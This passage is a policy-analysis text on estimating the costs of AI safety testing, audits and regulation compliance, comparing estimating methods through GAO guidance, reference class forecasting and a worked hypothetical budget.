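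| US testing centre | What would it cost to do the Action Plan's tasks? | Itemised, with percentages for overhead, contracts and compute | Every task done | Dollars a year | Taxpayers | $84 million | Number of staff |
| One evaluation | What does it cost to run one test on one model? | Itemised | None | Dollars per run of the test | Whoever runs the test | $0.57 to about $20,000 | Choice of model and token limit |
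| Safety claim | How many trials does a claim need? | Evidence-based | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Dollars per claim | Usually the developer | $6,000 (3,000 trials at an invented $2) | Claimed failure rate |
| Outside audit | What would an auditor charge? | Expert judgement | One of four levels of assurance | Dollars per audit or per year | The developer, or a third party at higher levels | $300,000 to several million | Level of assurance |
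| EU AI Act | What would the law add to companies' costs? | Itemised per system, then scaled up by ratios | Compliance | Euros over five years | Companies | €1.0 to €2.4 billion, or €31 billion | Share of systems that are high-risk |
| US reporting and privacy rules | How many hours would compliance take? | Official, industry and language-model judgement | Compliance | Hours per company in the first year | Companies | 120 to 333 official hours; 90 to 1,140 from language models | Hours per company |
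| Developers' own figures | How much goes to safety now? | Observed spending | None | Share of compute | Developers | About 6% of R&D compute at Anthropic | What counts as safety work |
| National effort | How much is worth spending? | Optimal spending | The last dollar buys a dollar of safety | Share of GDP a year | Society | At least 1% in most of Jones's scenarios; zero at his baseline once every year's cost is counted | How much risk the spending removes |

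Only four of the results are in dollars, and they cover different things: one government centre for a year, one test, one claim and one audit.

### Differences in scope and disagreements about facts

To find out how far two estimates disagree, a planner can restate both for the same work, payer and period, then check how much of the gap remains, which is sometimes none. IFP's estimates of $26 million and $84 million use the same salary and multipliers, and differ only in how many tasks the centre takes on. OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring and Anthropic's 6 percent for safety research have different denominators, so both could describe the same company.

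Only part of the gap between the EU estimates is a real disagreement. The €31 billion estimate is 13 times the official study's €2.4 billion, but it counts every AI system as high-risk, while its author defended a share of at most 35 percent. At 35 percent, with a deduction for work that firms already do, the cost is €8.5 billion. That is still 3.5 times the official figure, because the two sides disagree about how many systems the law would cover. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes mostly from including systems that neither side expected the strict rules to cover.

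Some of the disputed facts would be easy to check. California could ask businesses how long their risk assessments took, and a testing body will know what a run costs when it gets its first invoice. Other facts will stay uncertain for years. Nobody knows how to measure the effect of a billion dollars of safety work on the chance of extinction, and the economists' totals depend heavily on that number.

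An acceptable failure rate depends on how much risk the funder will tolerate, so better data can't settle it. An estimator who assumes one failure in 1,000 without saying so has made that decision for the funder. An estimate is more useful if it gives the cost at several failure rates so the funder can choose.

### Which method suits which decision

GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* sets out 12 steps for preparing an estimate. The first is to define its purpose, which depends on how people will use it.

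An itemised estimate is the best choice for next year's budget, because a manager has to hire particular people and pay particular bills. It also shows what the organisation would lose if the budget were cut, which a total copied from another institute can't do.

A developer deciding whether it can claim that a model is safe enough to release needs an evidence-based estimate. A large safety team does not support that claim if it ran only 50 trials. The estimate may also show that the developer cannot afford enough trials to support the claim, in which case it has to restrict the system or claim less.

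Legislators judging a proposed law need to know its incremental cost. Suppose a developer already pays $400,000 a year (an invented figure) for an outside review, and a new law requires a $1 million audit. If the audit replaces the review, the law adds $600,000 in fees, plus any extra staff time. The full $1 million would overstate the added cost for this developer but would be about right for a competitor that had never hired an auditor.

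Of these methods, only optimal spending addresses the scale of a national effort, but it is better at showing which assumptions matter than at producing a figure. In Jones's model, the optimal amount can be zero or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on how much safety a dollar buys. A government could reasonably decide to fund research into that question first.

Ratios are most useful as a check. GAO suggests using analogies to cross-check more detailed estimates, and warns that an analogy relies on a single data point. A formula fitted to many past projects is stronger, but only for projects of similar size. In one of GAO's examples, a formula based on 11 past projects gives the cost of setting up a site as $82,800 plus $26,500 per workstation. Those projects had between 7 and 47 workstations, so GAO considers the formula unsuitable for a site with 2 or 200. Comparisons of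 the US testing centre's budget rest mainly on one peer, the UK institute, which isn't enough to fit a formula.

### How well the methods perform

Most of the evidence comes from weapons, construction and hospitals. No published study seems to have compared AI safety budgets with what the work eventually cost.

Large US defence programmes must get a second estimate from a team outside the programme. According to GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, these independent estimates are usually higher than the programme's own and closer to the final cost. An office that wants approval for its project benefits from a low estimate. In arguments about AI regulation, the incentive is often the opposite, because a company that opposes a rule benefits from a high estimate of what it would cost. A planner should therefore consider who produced each estimate, and why, before deciding whether to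 raise it.

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using the record of similar projects. The planner works out how far each past project exceeded its original estimate, then adds enough to the new estimate to cover the overruns seen in, say, half or four-fifths of those projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented the first practical use of the method, for large transport projects. He argued that relying on past results avoids both honest optimism and deliberate underestimates.

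Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favourable results for the method. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, it gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but simpler statistical methods did better once a detailed design existed. A study of road projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already accurate. Using it on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

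Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that reference class forecasting predicted cost and time better than the most common traditional methods. But Cantarelli and colleagues point out that the comparison used a single construction project, and that the method was more accurate only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. They also describe critics who blame overruns more on complexity and uncertainty than on optimism.

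AI testing doesn't yet have an obvious set of similar projects to use for predicting cost overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average overruns of 40 percent for rail, 73 percent for information technology and 157 percent for the Olympic Games. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its expanded US testing centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. An average rail overrun would raise that range to $217 million to $385 million, and an average information technology overrun would raise it to $268 million to $476 million. Such a correction makes less sense for an annual budget, because an agency with a fixed appropriation usually can't overspend and instead runs fewer tests if the money runs out.

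Another common approach is to give each cost a range and have a computer draw values from all the ranges thousands of times. GAO recommends this because it shows how likely a given budget is to be enough, but the result depends on how the estimator describes the risks. In GAO's example, the basic estimate for 32 unmanned aircraft is $2.47 billion. That budget has about a 15 percent chance of being enough when the estimator assigns a range to each part of the aircraft, and about a 1 percent chance when the ranges describe specific risks such as late materials. For an 80 percent chance, the budget would have to be $2.79 billion with the first set of ranges and $3.08 billion with the second.

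The ranges tend to be too narrow. GAO reports that experts identify, at best, only about 70 percent of the possible range, so it suggests treating an expert's lowest and highest figures as the 15th and 85th percentiles. The UK government's report on transport projects, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, links simulations and other traditional forecasting methods to large cost overruns.

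Health economists have compared two ways of costing the same services. In micro-costing, analysts measure each input separately, such as staff time and drugs. In gross costing, they might divide a programme's annual budget by its number of patients. *An Introduction to Costing and the Types of Costs Used* describes this as useful for a first assessment or when detailed data are missing. *Health economics and quality of life in a feasibility RCT*, a plan for a trial in children with appendicitis, cites differences of 9 to 66 percent between the two methods. *What is the value of collecting detailed costing data in clinical trials?* reports preliminary results from British eye clinics, where detailed costing put a follow-up consultation at £74, compared with a national tariff of £53.

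A more detailed method doesn't always produce a higher estimate. *Cost Assessment of Inpatient Care Episodes of Stroke in Romania* cites an analysis by Clement and colleagues in which neither method consistently gave higher figures. Detailed studies often omit costs that several services share, and *Comparison of Economic Evaluation Methods Across Low‐income, Middle‐income and High‐income Countries* warns that this can lead to marked underestimates.

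This supports part of IFP's approach to the US centre. A percentage is a sensible way to include shared costs such as building security and personnel departments, which are hard to assign to any one task. Testing compute is different because a planner can trace it to particular test runs.

In the hospital comparisons, both methods start from recorded spending, so their estimates are usually within a factor of two of each other. If two AI safety estimates differ by a factor of ten, the planner should look first for a difference in scope, or for an input that isn't based on data.

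### A combined budget

Suppose a government testing body employs 60 technical staff at a loaded cost of $350,000 each. It has one support worker for every eight technical staff, on the same pay, and adds 10 percent for overhead. Most of the percentages in this hypothetical example follow IFP's.

The planner starts by setting the scope. In one year, the body will test 12 models in four risk areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each model in each area, it wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the model fails fewer than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. It won't audit companies or write international standards. Taxpayers will cover the whole cost.

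| Version of the budget | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overhead | 67.5 × $350,000 × 1.10 | $26.0 million |
| With contracts (10%) and compute (8%) | $26.0 million × 1.18 | $30.7 million |
| With compute based on the tests | $26.0 million + $2.6 million + $7.2 million | $35.8 million |
| With ten times as many runs | $26.0 million + $2.6 million + $72.0 million | $100.6 million |

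The one weak line in the second version is the $2.1 million for compute, which is set at 8 percent of the staff bill and so doesn't change with the number of models tested. The third version replaces it with 12 models × 4 risk areas × 3,000 runs × $50, or $7.2 million. A $50 run could use 50 million tokens, the limit in the UK institute's hacking tests, at the price assumed earlier of $1 per million. The combined budget takes its staff costs from an itemised estimate, its number of runs from an evidence-based one and its price per run from the cost of an evaluation. The planner has to delete the old compute line when adding the new one, or the total will include compute twice and come to $37.9 million.

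Changing one line of an estimate can make another too small. Each of the 144,000 runs produces a transcript, and spending half an hour reading each one would take 72,000 hours, a full year's work for 40 people. The body has only 60 technical staff, who also have to build the tests. Reading a random 2 percent of the transcripts would take 1,440 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

The scope also needs to specify whether the 95 percent confidence applies to each claim separately or to all 48 together. Three thousand runs per claim give 95 percent confidence in each one separately. For the same confidence that all 48 hold, the body would need about 6,900 clean runs per claim, which would raise the total to $45.1 million.

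Next, the planner tests how much each input affects the budget. GAO advises changing one input at a time and using a range with a documented basis, because an arbitrary "plus or minus 20 percent" reveals little. The ranges below come from figures in the earlier cases, and each row starts from the $35.8 million budget.

| Input changed | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per model and risk area | 300 to 30,000 (claims of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000) | $29.3 million to $100.6 million |
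| Price per run | $2 to $300 (an ordinary agent test to one attempt at an Erdős problem) | $28.9 million to $71.8 million |
| Loaded cost per person | $342,000 to $700,000 (federal pay to about double) | $35.1 million to $64.4 million |
| Contracts, as a share of staff and overhead | 10% to 58% (the two budgets for the US centre) | $35.8 million to $48.3 million |
| Support staff | One per ten to one per six technical staff | $35.2 million to $36.8 million |

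A planner with a week to improve this budget should spend it on the first two rows rather than the support ratio. The inputs in those two rows also interact. At 30,000 runs and $300 a run, the total is $460.6 million, far above anything in the table. Such interactions are why GAO cautions that changing inputs one at a time doesn't reveal the full range of possible costs.

The body can largely choose the number of runs, but it has to find out the price per run. It could therefore offer its funder a choice of claims, with a total cost for each. Across the same range of prices, claims of one failure in 100 would cost $28.6 million to $32.9 million in total, and claims of one in 10,000 would cost $31.5 million to $460.6 million. The body can't choose the number of runs entirely freely, because tests that reuse similar prompts can need about ten times as many runs to support the same claim.

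For the one-in-1,000 claims, suppose a run has a 25 percent chance of costing $2, a 50 percent chance of costing $50 and a 25 percent chance of costing $300. The average total is then $43.1 million, which is $7.3 million more than the budget based on the most likely price. The average is higher because the price can rise $250 above the most likely price but fall only $48 below it. An organization that always budgeted for the most likely price would run short over many years, even if its estimates were unbiased.

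Dividing a budget by the number of technical staff is a quick way to check it. The $35.8 million budget comes to about $596,000 per person, compared with roughly $570,000 in IFP's full version and up to $860,000 at the UK institute. The $100.6 million version comes to $1.68 million per person, about twice the UK figure. It could still be right, since much of the UK institute's compute is outside its budget, but the planner should be able to explain the difference.

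Once testing starts, actual costs can replace the assumed ones. GAO suggests asking whether a piece of work is at least 25 percent complete before using its costs to predict the rest. Here, that means after three of the 12 models. If those runs cost an average of $80 instead of $50, the compute estimate rises to $11.5 million and the total to $40.1 million.

The planner also needs to know why the price was higher. If it was because one model wrote unusually long answers, the cost of the other nine might not change. But if each new model costs more to run than the last, as the trend among the best-scoring models suggests, even $80 will be too low. GAO warns that extrapolating from past costs is invalid when the process being costed isn't stable, which is a good reason to repeat this step after every few models.

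### When to average estimates

Averaging two totals that cover different scopes gives a number that describes neither. The Federation of American Scientists puts the running cost of its expanded centre at $67 million to $155 million a year, with a midpoint of $111 million. Averaging the midpoint with IFP's $84 million gives $97.5 million. But the Federation's centre would have its own high-security computing facilities, and IFP's budget has no line for building any, so the average would include some money to run such facilities but none to build them.

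The result is close to the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but this is a coincidence.

Two estimates can diverge even when they start with the same scope. GAO describes two cost estimates for US polar icebreakers that used different versions of the ship's design. The teams met twice to reconcile their results, but not after the final changes, which altered the weight of the propulsion system, among other things. Averaging the estimates would have mixed the costs of two different designs.

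The two itemised budgets for the US testing centre, $84 million and $59.2 million, are much closer in scope because both are based on the Action Plan. Their average, $71.6 million, would hide their differences in staff numbers and in how much work goes to contractors. A planner would learn more by listing the tasks and deciding who should do each one.

Averaging does help when separate teams estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes. Suppose two teams estimate the price of a test run and each is typically off by $20. If the correlation between their errors is r, then:

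*typical error of the average = $20 × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)*

If the two teams' errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to about $14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both teams used the same old price list, averaging reduces it only to $19. If both teams forgot that developers charge for the tokens a model reads, averaging wouldn't correct the omission.

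The more reliable estimate should count for more. The standard method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error. If one team estimates $40 a run with a typical error of $10, and the other estimates $60 with a typical error of $20, the first estimate gets four times the weight of the second. The combined estimate is $44 a run, with a typical error of about $9 if the two teams' errors are unrelated.

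One extreme answer can also distort a simple average. The three language models' estimates of the hours needed for quarterly reports to the Commerce Department were 280, 380 and 1,140. Their average is 600, while the median is 380.

Evidence from project costing suggests that combining past records with a detailed cost model gives better estimates than using either alone. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Bordley that started with the costs of similar projects and updated them with a forecast for the new one. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either source, although the study used simulated decisions instead of real projects. A testing body could estimate its price per run the same way, starting from last year's invoices and adjusting the figure after a small trial on each new AI model.
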